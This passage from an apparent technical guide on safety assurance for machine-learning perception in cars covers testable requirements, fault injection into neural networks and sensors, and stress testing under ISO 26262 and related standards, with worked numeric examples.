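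MLR2 also needs to specify whether the network must reach 0.90 in every combination or only on average, and to replace levels such as "medium" fog, which have no physical meaning. If it gave visibility in metres and rain in millimetres per hour, the car could measure whether it is still inside the permitted range. This matters because the network Hawkins selected met MLR1 only up to a certain level of artificial haze. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to report such a limit to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can then restrict the ODD.

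Any requirement on an average should also specify the operational profile over which the average is taken. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes two careful testers who measure 94% and 86% for the same classifier because the requirement did not specify the mix of cases. A pairwise test set does not supply the right mix either, since it does not reflect how often each combination occurs.

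### Data requirements that a team can fail

A data requirement is useful only if a bad data set would violate it. Several of the five data requirements in the traffic-sign example are too easy to meet or encourage the wrong thing.

| Requirement | Weakness | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| DR1 | "Sufficiently representative" has no measure | Set limits for resolution, mounting height and angle, and record a test set with the production camera in Britain |
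| DR2 | A data set with very few British signs complies | Require every sign in the ODD to appear |
| DR3 | A box around the whole image complies | Allow a box at most 10% larger than the smallest one that contains the sign |
| DR4 | A wildlife warning counts as much as a stop sign | Set minimum numbers according to risk |
| DR5 | One image per combination complies | Set a minimum number of independent images for each |

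The images in the example came from German roads. To meet DR2, the team removed signs that do not exist in Britain, but the data still lacks British signs that do not exist in Germany. Most German signs also stand on the right of the road, while most British signs stand on the left. Mirroring the images would correct the position of the signs but reverse their lettering.

For DR4, the team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs. This balances the classes, but the individual signs in the regulations are no longer equally represented. Salay and Czarnecki recommend that the data cover high-risk inputs more thoroughly, so that the network makes fewer errors on them. Here, that means including more stop signs and more objects that resemble them. Hawkins notes that the verification data should not be balanced the way the development data is.

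The upper limit suggested for DR3 comes from AMLAS and SMIRK. Requirements on labels need to cover more than the size of the box, because even the same annotator is not always consistent. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and matched their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. Better procedures help, as in a medical study cited by AMLAS in which a model's errors fell by 30% once three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of by majority vote. A data requirement can therefore specify how annotators resolve doubtful cases and how often two of them must agree.

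The data requirements should also specify how to divide the data. SMIRK's developers kept all frames of a video sequence in the same set, since nearly identical images in the training and validation sets would make the network look better than it is. They also reserved three simulated people, including the only child, for the final verification. This makes the test harder and more informative, but the network never trained on a child as a result.

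A table with safety requirements as rows and data requirements as columns helps to find gaps. In the traffic-sign example, the row for SR2 would have been nearly empty. SMIRK's table lacks a column for negative examples. It also marks the limit on repeated misses as unrelated to the data, although testing that limit requires unbroken sequences of images.

### A checklist for a single requirement

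The checklist below resembles the York template for lane-keeping but adds a trace to a hazard. ISO/PAS 8800 requires each refined AI safety requirement to trace either to its source, such as a safety requirement on the AI system, or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. The example rewrites SR1 with placeholder numbers.

| Item | What to state | Example for stop signs |
|---|---|---|
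| Context | Where and when the requirement applies, in measurable terms | British roads, up to 40 mph (64 km/h), daylight, visibility above 200 m, at most 10% of the sign hidden |
| Metric | What the tester counts | Approaches in which the software confirms the sign in time |
| Threshold | The limit, at the settings used in the car | At least 999 in 1,000 |
| Time window | How many frames, and by when | Detections in at least 15 of the 25 frames between 80 m and 65 m from the sign |
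| Confidence | How sure the test must make the team, and on what data | 95%, on approaches kept apart from the training data |
| Trace | The hazard, and the steps that lead to the number | The car enters a junction without stopping; permitted misses per 1,000 miles; permitted misses per sign |

The entries must be consistent with each other. At 64 km/h, the car covers the 15 metres in the time window in about 0.84 seconds, which gives 25 frames at 30 a second. It then needs about 62 metres to react and stop comfortably, so 65 metres leaves a small margin. The threshold and the confidence level determine how many test approaches are needed, here about 3,000 independent ones with no misses. If the team cannot run that many, it should find out before training begins, while it can still add a map check or lower the permitted speed.

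## Testing with injected faults

A requirement to confirm the stop sign in 999 of 1,000 approaches is written for a car whose camera and computer work. The car must also stay safe when a memory bit flips or a cable comes loose, but months of test driving may include neither. Engineers therefore cause such faults deliberately and record how the system responds, a method called fault injection. ISO 26262 recommends it for hardware, software and whole systems, but a learned component needs a different list of faults.

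### What ISO 26262 uses fault injection for

Under Part 5 of the standard, hardware engineers corrupt signals in a circuit or a simulation of it to check that a safety mechanism such as error-correcting memory works. The results also support their estimate of diagnostic coverage, the share of faults that the mechanisms detect. Under Part 6, software engineers corrupt variables or alter the code to test the error handling. Under Part 4, the team tests the whole system, for example by unplugging the radar and measuring how soon the car reaches a safe state. Skoglund and colleagues chose fault injection to test whether their battery monitor detects disagreement between redundant inputs and between related sensors.

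In the classic fault models, a permanent fault fixes a bit at 0 or 1 ("stuck-at"), and a transient fault inverts a bit once ("bit flip"). Engineers can produce real faults with radiation or a disturbed power supply, but changing bit values in software costs less and gives them more control.

Clause 9.4.3 of Part 6 lists fault injection as method (c) for testing a software unit. Salay and Czarnecki leave its wording unchanged. They consider the method applicable to learned components but adapt how they inject faults to the type of model. For a neural network, their example is to change weights at random after training. Random changes during training are instead meant to help the network generalise.

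Injecting faults into the code, as engineers do with programmed software, reveals little about a neural network. The code repeats the same few arithmetic operations, so changing it usually spoils every output, and any test will detect that. Changing a weight, however, leaves the program running normally and may affect the outputs for only a few images.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. Networks often store weights as floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent that sets the size and a significand that holds the digits. Here is what one flip does to a weight of 0.05 in the common 32-bit format.

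| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the significand | 0.05, changed by about 4 billionths |
| Highest bit of the significand | 0.034 |
| Sign | −0.05 |
| Second-highest bit of the exponent | Practically 0 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |

In the 16-bit format, the last of these flips gives a value of about 3,300. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a flip can change it by at most half its range. The team should therefore inject faults into the installed version of the network, whose weights may have lower precision than those of the trained original.

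### Five places to inject a fault

| Place | What the team injects | Real fault it stands for | Requirement it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Missing, late or frozen images; a constant reading | Loose cable, overloaded data link, broken sensor | Detect invalid input and switch to the fallback |
| Stored weights | Flipped bits; an outdated weight file | Radiation, worn memory, a mistake during an update | Protect the memory and verify the file |
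| Intermediate values | Flipped bits in the results of a layer | A transient fault in the processor | Check ranges and repeat the computation |
| Training data and labels | Missing images, shifted boxes, wrong classes | Gaps in collection, annotators' mistakes | Verify the data set (MLDS2) |
| Perception output | Objects removed, added, moved or delayed | Any of the above, or an error of the intact network | Tolerate such errors in tracking and planning |

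*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) lists outdated models and wrong file paths among the causes of failure. The example of the outdated weight file comes from this survey. Yu, Tan and colleagues found gaps between the faults that existing tools simulate and real failures, and they recommend basing injected faults on incident reports.

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports results for sensor faults from a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which the driving software runs on its real embedded computer and a simulator supplies the camera images. With 1% of the images missing, the car completed 99.6% of vehicle-following runs and 97.1% of overtaking runs. With 10% missing, it completed 94% of vehicle-following runs but only 55% of overtaking runs. A requirement on missing images therefore needs to specify the manoeuvre. Fog also degrades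 images, but no component has failed, so it belongs in a stress test.

The same test setup also flipped bits in the processor during perception, planning and control. Flips in control did the most harm and flips in perception the least. This makes sense because less software runs after the control step to correct an error.

Label faults need a different procedure, because their effect appears only after training. A team can first test its label check by planting 200 wrong labels. Suppose the check finds 160 of them, along with 400 genuine mistakes. If genuine mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the check has found about 80% of them, and about 100 remain. The team can then train networks on data with more and more wrong labels, and use the point at which the networks exceed their error limit to set the data requirement for label accuracy.

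The perception output is the most convenient place to inject faults, because the team needs no access to the network. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), using a simulated car that had to cross a stream of traffic at an intersection without signals. They ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them. They reported odds ratios, where the odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without.

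| Error in the perception output | Odds of a collision, compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| One vehicle missing | 5.2 times |
| Everything in one region missing | 4.9 times |
| Directions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| A vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Information 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.8 times |
| Wrong distances | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

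These ratios probably understate the effect of each error. In half of the test conditions, the program determined at random at the start of each run whether to inject anything, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, only about 18% of those runs contained an error, but the analysis compares all of them with the error-free runs. A team that repeats the experiment should group the runs by whether they actually contained an error.

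### Errors that the intact network would make anyway

A network with a flipped bit in one of its weights still makes its ordinary errors, which the team must not attribute to the hardware. The safest way to separate these from errors caused by the fault is to run the same images with and without it. In this invented example, the team flips one bit in the detector, which misses 40 of 1,000 pedestrians without the fault.

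| | Detected with the fault | Missed with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Detected without the fault | 946 | 14 |
| Missed without the fault | 2 | 38 |

The fault raises the total from 40 misses to 52. It causes 14 new misses, but the detector also happens to find two people it had missed before. The 14 new misses count towards the hardware target in ISO 26262. The 38 misses that occur with or without the fault are functional insufficiencies, which the team assesses under ISO 21448.

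Under clause 9.4.3, Salay and Czarnecki want the team to assess each failure on the test set, whatever the ASIL, because developers can fix every software error on a known input. The team therefore needs to assess the 38 misses even if the hardware meets its target.

Pairing is harder in a simulation where the car's actions change what happens next, because two fault-free runs can differ. The team then needs many reference runs. The overtaking results above lack this reference, since the published figures do not show how often the car fails with fewer than 1% of images missing. For label faults, the reference has to be several networks trained on the uncorrupted data, because retraining alone changes some outputs.

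### A campaign in six steps

A campaign is a planned series of injections. For bit flips in the weights of a pedestrian detector, it could go as follows.

1. **Fault list.** The team specifies each fault by its location, its start, its duration and the new value. A flipped weight lasts until the computer next loads the weights, while a fault in an intermediate value may affect a single image.
2. **Injection point.** The team changes the weights in the memory of the installed network, or in an exact copy of it. If it leaves out some memory because error correction protects it, it needs evidence that the correction works.
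3. **Workload.** Each faulty network drives through a varied set of encounters. A flip that affects only the detection of cyclists would look harmless in a test without cyclists.
4. **Reference run.** The intact network drives through the same encounters, often enough to show the normal variation.
5. **Outcome classes.** The team defines the classes before it sees any results.
6. **Sample size.** The team draws the flips at random from all bits and chooses a number large enough for the precision it needs.

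Suppose 10,000 random flips give these invented results.

| Outcome | Flips |
|---|---|
| No output changes | 8,600 |
| Some outputs change, but the car stays safe | 1,150 |
| The program crashes, hangs or reports an error | 230 |
| The car violates a safety goal without any warning | 20 |

The third class is harmless only if the fallback works. For a driverless vehicle, the team has to test whether the second braking path takes over when the detector's program hangs.

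Of the 10,000 injected flips, 20 were harmful, a share of 0.2% with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12% to 0.31%. Even if none had been harmful, the team could not claim a share of zero. When n random injections cause no harm, the upper limit on the share at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which is 0.03% here.

An average can also obscure differences between bit positions, so the team should report each position separately. For example, the highest exponent bit accounts for one in 32 flips. If only those flips were harmful, an overall rate of 0.2% would mean that 6.4% of them were harmful.

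Running time limits the sample size. Yuan and Kurdahi assume 12 minutes for each hardware-in-the-loop run, including setup, so 10,000 runs would take 2,000 hours. A more practical approach is to run the large sample on recorded drives or in a fast simulation and repeat a selection on the real computer. They also estimate that each type of fault takes 12 hours to prepare. They trained a language model that writes a test in 10 minutes, but its overtaking tests with 10% of images missing gave a success rate of 62% instead of 55%. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but the team should not calculate failure rates from them.

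### From harmful bit flips to a failure rate

The campaign measures how many flips do harm, while the hardware target limits failures per hour. The connection is

failures per hour = flips per hour × share of flips that do harm

Suppose the memory that holds the weights has 2 × 10⁻⁶ bit flips per hour. This figure is also invented; a real one would come from the memory's supplier. If 0.2% of flips are harmful, they cause 4 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ at the upper end of the confidence interval.

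Both values are below the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, but that limit covers all the hardware that could violate the safety goal, including the camera and the brake controller. If the team allots a tenth of the limit to the weight memory, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, the values are four to six times too high.

Error-correcting memory is the obvious remedy. It usually corrects one flipped bit in each memory word and detects two without correcting them. If 1% of the events flip two bits in the same word, 2 × 10⁻⁸ uncorrected events per hour remain. The memory stays within its budget if at most 5% of double flips do harm. The team needs a separate campaign to show this, because the 0.2% applies to single flips. The team can reduce the rate further by requiring the computer to reload the weights whenever the memory detects a double flip.

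The calculation assumes that each injection covers as much driving as the car does between reloads of the weights. If the test covers ten minutes and the car drives for two hours between reloads, the real share of harmful flips could be considerably higher.

### Stuck bits in a battery estimator

Skoglund and colleagues injected faults into the inputs of their battery-charge estimator, an LSTM recurrent network. The network receives voltage, current and temperature as 64-bit numbers scaled between 0 and 1. In each experiment, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle and compared the estimates with those from the original data. They tested bit positions 3 to 64, for a total of 372 experiments (62 positions × 3 inputs × 2 values).

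Voltage faults affected the estimates most, followed by current and then temperature faults. Faults in the exponent had the largest effect, and in the significand the effect fell steeply from one bit to the next. Bits stuck at 0 changed the temperature data more than the voltage or current data, but these temperature faults changed the estimates least. The size of an input error is therefore not a reliable measure of its effect, because the network weights its inputs differently. The data came from a battery at room temperature, where the temperature input probably carries little information, so the ranking of the inputs could be different in winter.

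The effect also depended on the state of charge. The fault disturbed the estimates only below about 44% charge, when the scaled voltage had fallen below one half. A scaled voltage of 0.4, for example, has a 0 in position 11, and fixing that bit at 1 turns it into 1.6. A scaled voltage of 0.8 already has a 1 there, so the fault doesn't change it, and a test with a nearly full battery would have missed the fault.

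Skoglund and colleagues left out positions 1 and 2 (the sign and the highest exponent bit) because the resulting values could have caused exceptions in the program. But a fault injection test under ISO 26262 should show how the program handles such values. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters*, discussed below, excludes the highest exponent bit for a similar reason. A team that copies either fault list should test the excluded bits separately.

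Other points also limit the experiment's use in a safety case. A stuck bit differs from a stuck reading, the sensor failure listed in ISO 26262, because the other 63 bits keep changing. The error measures ignore direction, although the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. The experiment also did not include the monitor.

### DriveFI: random and targeted faults in a complete driving system

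Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) ran an early fault-injection campaign on complete driving systems using DriveFI, a tool they present in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 in simulation, with 50 fault-free reference runs for each driving scenario. They classed a run as hazardous if the car came within 1 metre of an obstacle ahead or strayed 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

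They first injected 2,400 random bit flips into the graphics processor that ran DriveAV. Of these, 1.9% silently changed a driving command and 7.35% made the software crash or hang, but none led to a hazard. The system computed new commands from new sensor data several times a second, and its filters smoothed out brief errors. By the 3/n rule, the result is compatible with one hazard in 800 flips. At the flip rate assumed earlier, that would mean 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, so even several weeks of testing could not have shown that the memory in the earlier example stays within its budget.

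Jha and colleagues then corrupted whole variables in the software, for example by setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting an obstacle. Apollo offered 98,400 combinations of fault type and moment in each scenario, and simulating all of them for one scenario would have taken 615 days. They instead built a statistical model of how an error spreads through the software. The model looked for faults that would turn a positive safety margin into a negative one, where

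safety margin = free distance ahead − stopping distance

The model selected 561 faults from three scenarios in less than four hours. Simulating them took another 54 hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard. These 460 occurred in only 68 of 7,200 scenes, typically just after a pedestrian had first appeared or when the car was starting to brake. The model found no critical fault in one scenario, which had no vehicle ahead or behind, and this shows how much a result depends on the workload.

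The 82% shows how well the search worked, but it can't be used to estimate how often faults do harm, because the model selected these faults for their effect. In *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to test every fault in a modern automotive chip and suggest using reinforcement learning to choose the next injection, though they have not yet tested the idea. Results from their method would have the same limitation. A team can use targeted injection to find weaknesses and random injection to estimate how often faults do harm.

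DriveFI also ranks parts of the software by how often a fault brought the car closer to an obstacle, or further from its lane centre, than in any reference run. For Apollo, the figure was 46% for the steering angle and 7% for the throttle. With only 50 reference runs, a new fault-free run would also fall outside one of these two extremes up to 4% of the time. Normal variation between runs could therefore explain much of the throttle figure, but little of the steering figure.

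### Flipped weights in a current driver-assistance network

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flipped two bits at a time in the stored weights of OpenPilot, an open-source system that steers and keeps its distance while the driver supervises. They selected the 100 weights with the most influence on the predicted path, then tried the bits of these weights one after another and kept those that shifted the path most. In some runs they also waited for a dangerous moment, such as a short gap to the car ahead, before flipping the bits. Each row with faults summarises 400 one-minute simulated drives.

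| Flipped bits and timing | Too close to the car ahead | Leaves the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random weights, random time | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected bits, random time | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected bits, dangerous moment | 42% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Almost all of the harm comes from which bits are flipped, and the timing adds little. Nearly all the selected bits were exponent or sign bits. The random faults made no measurable difference, since the intact system also left its lane in 1% of runs. However, this row cannot be used to estimate the share of harmful faults when calculating a failure rate, because the random faults flipped only sign bits, not exponent bits.

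Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and stores its weights in 16 bits. With faults in selected bits, the car came too close to the vehicle ahead in 35% of runs and left its lane in 50%. These figures come from only 40 runs, so the 35% has a confidence interval from about 21% to 52%. The redesigned network clearly still has the weakness, but these results do not show whether it is smaller.

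The danger from random hardware faults may still be small. If 1,000 out of 800 million weight bits were this harmful, one of them would flip about 2.5 × 10⁻¹² times per hour at the rate assumed earlier. An attacker who can alter the memory would choose those bits deliberately, so the result matters more for cybersecurity. Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because ordinary error-correcting memory cannot correct them. That is true only if both bits lie in the same memory word, so a team repeating the search should restrict it to such pairs.

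*Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) reports a fault-injection campaign on vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network. The campaign flipped random bits in the weights and repeated the injections until the measured accuracy reached a 95% confidence level. Of the three types tested, Swin lost accuracy more abruptly than ViT and DeiT, and larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones. A carmaker that replaces its network with a larger one should therefore repeat the fault injection, even if the computer and memory stay the same.

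### Turning the results into requirements

Each harmful outcome should lead either to a new requirement or to a recorded reason for accepting it. The campaigns above suggest several requirements.

| Finding | New requirement |
|---|---|
| A flipped exponent bit produces an enormous intermediate value | The software shall compare the results of each layer with stored limits |
| A bit stuck at 1 raises a scaled voltage from 0.4 to 1.6 | The estimator shall reject scaled inputs outside the range from 0 to 1 |
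| A bit stuck at 0 lowers a scaled voltage from 0.8 to almost 0 | The monitor shall compare the voltage with a second, independent measurement |
| Deleting an obstacle endangers Apollo but not DriveAV, which also detects free space | A separate function shall confirm that the road ahead is free |
| Full throttle for 30 images in a row leaves Apollo too little time to brake | The vehicle shall detect and override an implausible throttle command within a stated time |

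The second and third rows show why one check is rarely enough. A range check will catch the value 1.6 because it is impossible. It will miss a value near 0, which is within the permitted range, and a check for sudden jumps would also miss it because the fault was present from the start.

To set the limits in the first row, the team records the largest and smallest values that each layer produces on many normal images, and adds a margin. A valid but unusual image can still produce values outside these limits, so the team has to repeat the ordinary performance tests with the checks switched on.

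The reaction to a violated limit depends on the fault. Repeating the computation gives the correct result after a transient fault in the processor. If a bit has flipped in a stored weight, the result stays wrong until the computer reloads the weights from a protected copy. A practical requirement is to repeat the computation once, reload the weights if the value is still out of range, and switch to the fallback if that does not help. The team must also state how long this may take, since at 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second.

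The team then repeats the campaign. Suppose the range checks stop 18 of the 20 harmful flips in the earlier example. The harmful share falls to 0.02% and the estimated failure rate to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, below the budget of 10⁻⁹. However, with two harmful flips in 10,000, the confidence interval reaches 0.07%, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is above the budget. Testing about 30,000 flips with the same harmful share would bring the upper end below it. These should be new random flips, because the team designed the checks after studying the first 10,000.

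## Stress testing the component and the whole vehicle

A stress test puts the car under extreme load or in extreme surroundings. Unlike in a fault injection test, every part of the car works. ISO (2018) describes the method in Part 4 of the standard as verifying "correct operation under high operational loads or high demands from the environment". Its examples include a busy data bus (the shared line on which the car's computers exchange messages), electrical shocks, extreme user inputs, and extreme temperature or humidity.

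Part 4 lists stress tests among the methods for demonstrating robustness and rates them separately for three stages of integration.

| Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware with its software | + | + | + | ++ |
| System | o | + | ++ | ++ |
| Vehicle | + | + | ++ | ++ |

These ratings suit a brake controller better than a pedestrian detector. In a car with a driver, failing to brake for a pedestrian is only an ASIL A hazard, and at that level ISO 26262 makes no recommendation for a system stress test. Yet a detector is most likely to fail in fog, low sun and crowds. Such failures also fall outside Part 4, because ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance. The team should therefore choose its stress tests from the triggering conditions in its hazard analysis, whatever the ASIL. Results on overload and heat then support the safety argument under ISO 26262, and results on fog and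 glare support the one under ISO 21448.

Conventional stress testing also assumes that a system that passes the extreme case will pass milder ones. Electronics that work at 85 °C, for example, will normally work at 60 °C. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), this assumption generally fails for automated driving. Experiments on eight autopilots showed that they lacked the consistency it requires. A car might, for instance, brake for a pedestrian 25 metres away but try to steer around one at 35 metres. The adapted tests therefore need several stress levels between normal and extreme.

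### Crowded scenes and hot computers

Many detection networks do the same arithmetic for every image, so they take about as long on a crowded scene as on an empty one. The later steps take longer as the number of objects grows. In the traffic-sign system that Hawkins describes, a classifier labels the contents of each bounding box, and a database then tracks the objects. The timings below are invented and assume 0.25 milliseconds to classify an object and 0.002 milliseconds to compare a new detection with one tracked object. At 20 images a second, the computer has 50 milliseconds for each image.

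| Objects in the scene | Network | Classifying | Tracking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 ms | 5 ms | 0.8 ms | 34 ms |
| 40 | 28 ms | 10 ms | 3.2 ms | 41 ms |
| 60 | 28 ms | 15 ms | 7.2 ms | 50 ms |
| 100 | 28 ms | 25 ms | 20 ms | 73 ms |

At 60 objects, the software just misses its deadline. Heat can make it miss the deadline with fewer objects, because many chips slow down when hot to prevent damage. A chip that runs 20% slower needs 51 milliseconds to process 40 objects. A car can therefore pass the crowd test in a cool garage and the heat test on an empty road but still fail at a busy crossing on a hot day.

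The team also has to test what happens after a missed deadline. If the software queues waiting images, the delay keeps growing. After two seconds with 100 objects, the image being processed is 0.63 seconds old, and at 50 km/h the car has travelled almost 9 metres since the camera took it. If the software skips to the newest image instead, the delay stays near a tenth of a second. Skipping to the newest image is a requirement that a programmer can implement and a tester can check without any machine learning.

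Hawkins also notes that the object database has a finite capacity, so the software has to merge and discard objects. A good stress test fills the database with people on the pavement and then adds a child who has just run into the car's path. Software that discards the newest entry would discard the child. The test needs no realistic images because engineers can feed artificial lists of objects straight into the database.

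### From a haze curve to a visibility limit

For fog, glare and obscuration, the team changes the input in small steps and records where performance falls below the requirement. Hawkins reports such a test for the traffic-sign detector. The test used DeepCert, a method that combines tests with formal verification, to find the strength of artificial haze at which each candidate network fails. The selected network, Model 3b, met the required mean average precision of 0.9 up to a perturbation of 0.5. The stated aim was to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the published curve can't show this because it includes no human results.

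"Haze up to 0.5" is also unusable as a limit on the ODD, because no sensor in the car measures it. Hawkins does not state which visibility it corresponds to. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a set of simulated driving scenes in graded fog, use the standard physical model:

t = e^(−βd) and V = ln(20) / β

Here t is the share of an object's light that reaches the camera from distance d, and β describes how dense the fog is. V is the visibility, the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast.

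If a perturbation of 0.5 means that half the light arrives, V is 4.3 times the distance to the sign. The example's safety requirement is to detect the sign from 80 metres, so the tested limit corresponds to a visibility of about 346 metres. The other rows use FogDrive's three fog densities. The last column is the highest speed from which the car can stop at the sign if it reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes gently at 3 m/s².

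| Visibility | Light arriving from 80 m | Distance from which half arrives | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 346 m | 50% | 80 m | 74 km/h |
| 165 m | 23% | 38 m | 49 km/h |
| 100 m | 9% | 23 m | 37 km/h |
| 50 m | 0.8% | 12 m | 25 km/h |

On this reading, even FogDrive's lightest fog is well beyond the tested limit for a sign at 80 metres. The team could exclude visibility below 346 metres from the ODD or lower the permitted speed as visibility falls. The speeds are slightly too high because they leave no time to confirm the sign over several images. The team has to settle what 0.5 means first, since a different meaning would change the whole table.

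A uniform layer of haze also simulates fog poorly. In real fog, nearby objects are clear and distant ones disappear, so a single haze level can match only one distance. A filter that uses each pixel's depth, as FogDrive's does, avoids this problem.

The ODD limit should also allow for chance in the test. Suppose the network must find 95% of signs, and the team tests 400 independent signs at each fog level. At a visibility of 250 metres the network misses 16, which is a recall of 96%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 6%, more than the 5% allowed. At 300 metres it misses 10, and the upper bound is about 4%, so the ODD limit should be 300 metres.

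Glare and obscuration need different treatment. Hawkins grades glare by angle, at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and the car can calculate the sun's angle from the time, its position and its heading. Shining a lamp at the production camera is a better test than adding a bright patch to an existing photograph, because a real camera shortens its exposure when the sun enters the image, which darkens everything else. Obscuration is easy to grade as the share of the sign that is hidden (10% and 50% in the example), but the car can't measure how much of an undetected sign is behind a branch. It therefore can't enforce a limit on obscuration on the road unless the team provides another source of information, such as a map of known signs.

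### Searching for the likeliest failure

In graded tests, the tester chooses one or two conditions to vary. But a collision may happen only after an unlucky sequence of events, such as a pedestrian hesitating just as the sensor misjudges her position. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences in a simulator. Lee (2018) applied it to a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft in *Adaptive Stress Testing*.

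The method treats the car and its simulator as a closed box. At each time step, a search program chooses a disturbance, for example a small error in the measured position of another vehicle. The simulator moves everything forward one step and reports whether the car has crashed and how likely the disturbance was. The program learns by reinforcement learning which disturbances earn the highest total reward. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, define the reward as follows:

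- 0 if the run ends in a collision
- −α − c × d_min if the run ends without one, where d_min is the smallest distance to another vehicle during the run
- log p(a) at every other step, where p(a) is the probability density of the disturbance a

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total measures how likely the whole sequence was. The example below uses simple probabilities and takes α = 5,000 and c = 1,000 from Warner and colleagues' main experiments.

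| Probabilities of three disturbances | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.01 | Collision | −6.0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Collision | −6.9 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | No collision, closest distance 2 m | About −7,000 |

Any collision scores far better than none, and a likely collision scores better than an unlikely one. Until the search finds a collision, the distance term guides it by rewarding near misses.

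Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried the method on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph (40 km/h). The search controlled both the pedestrians' movements and the sensor errors. In the first of three scenarios, which had one pedestrian, deep reinforcement learning converged after 800,000 simulator steps. Tree search, an older technique, needed 491 million and found a less likely collision. The advantage was much smaller in the second scenario, where deep reinforcement learning needed 800,000 steps and tree search needed 1.85 million.

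Only the second scenario revealed a fault in the driving software. The software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so it reacted too late to a person walking steadily towards the crossing. The remedy was to make it consider people beyond the kerb as well. In the other two scenarios the pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe this as a general weakness of the search, which tends to find unavoidable collisions and to keep finding the same type. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

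The car in those experiments used a simple driving model. Warner and colleagues, at Stanford and the truck developer Torc, applied the method to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their test scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the search adds errors to that vehicle's perceived position. They compared adaptive stress testing with ordinary random sampling and with diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the 30% of runs that came closest to a collision.

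| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | Not comparable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing cost 2 cents of computing per collision, compared with 52 cents for the diffusion method. But it didn't find the most likely failures, even though its reward favors them. The diffusion method's collisions were more varied and came from errors that were far more probable. Four of its nine collisions were unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it can. The other five were failures of the planner, which an engineer can fix.

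The estimated likelihood of a failure also depends on the error model. Warner and colleagues let the position error grow with distance and score each time step separately. Under such a model, an error of two standard deviations in the same direction for 20 steps has a probability of about 10⁻³³. On a real road, a partly hidden car could easily cause such an error, because perception errors persist from one image to the next. A team should therefore include long-lasting errors in the error model before it trusts a ranking of failures by likelihood.

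### When the detector and the vehicle give different results

The collisions in the truck experiment depended most on errors just before impact. A component test that weights every image equally can therefore rank two detectors in the wrong order.

Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in the road. Its camera takes about 115 images over the last 80 metres. The car brakes only at the last moment, about 23 metres from the pedestrian, and has no tracker to fill in missed detections.

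| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the pedestrian | Between 80 and 50 m | For 0.4 seconds, starting at 23 m |
| Images missed | 43 | 8 |
| Recall on a recording at constant speed | 63% | 93% |
| Result in the vehicle | Stops in time | Hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h |

Detector A would fail almost any component test, but its misses do no harm here because the car does not need to act so early. The same misses would be harmful at motorway speed. Detector B looks good when tested on its own, and its faults appear only once it is in a car.

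The team can reduce such disagreements by reporting misses by distance, speed and duration, and by repeating the graded tests with the whole vehicle. In fog tests, the team should concentrate on the stretch just before the car must brake. A vehicle test may also give a better result than the component test, for instance because the radar triggers the brakes when the camera's detector misses someone. The team should then record both that the radar triggered the brakes and that the detector failed.

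### How far to trust altered and simulated data

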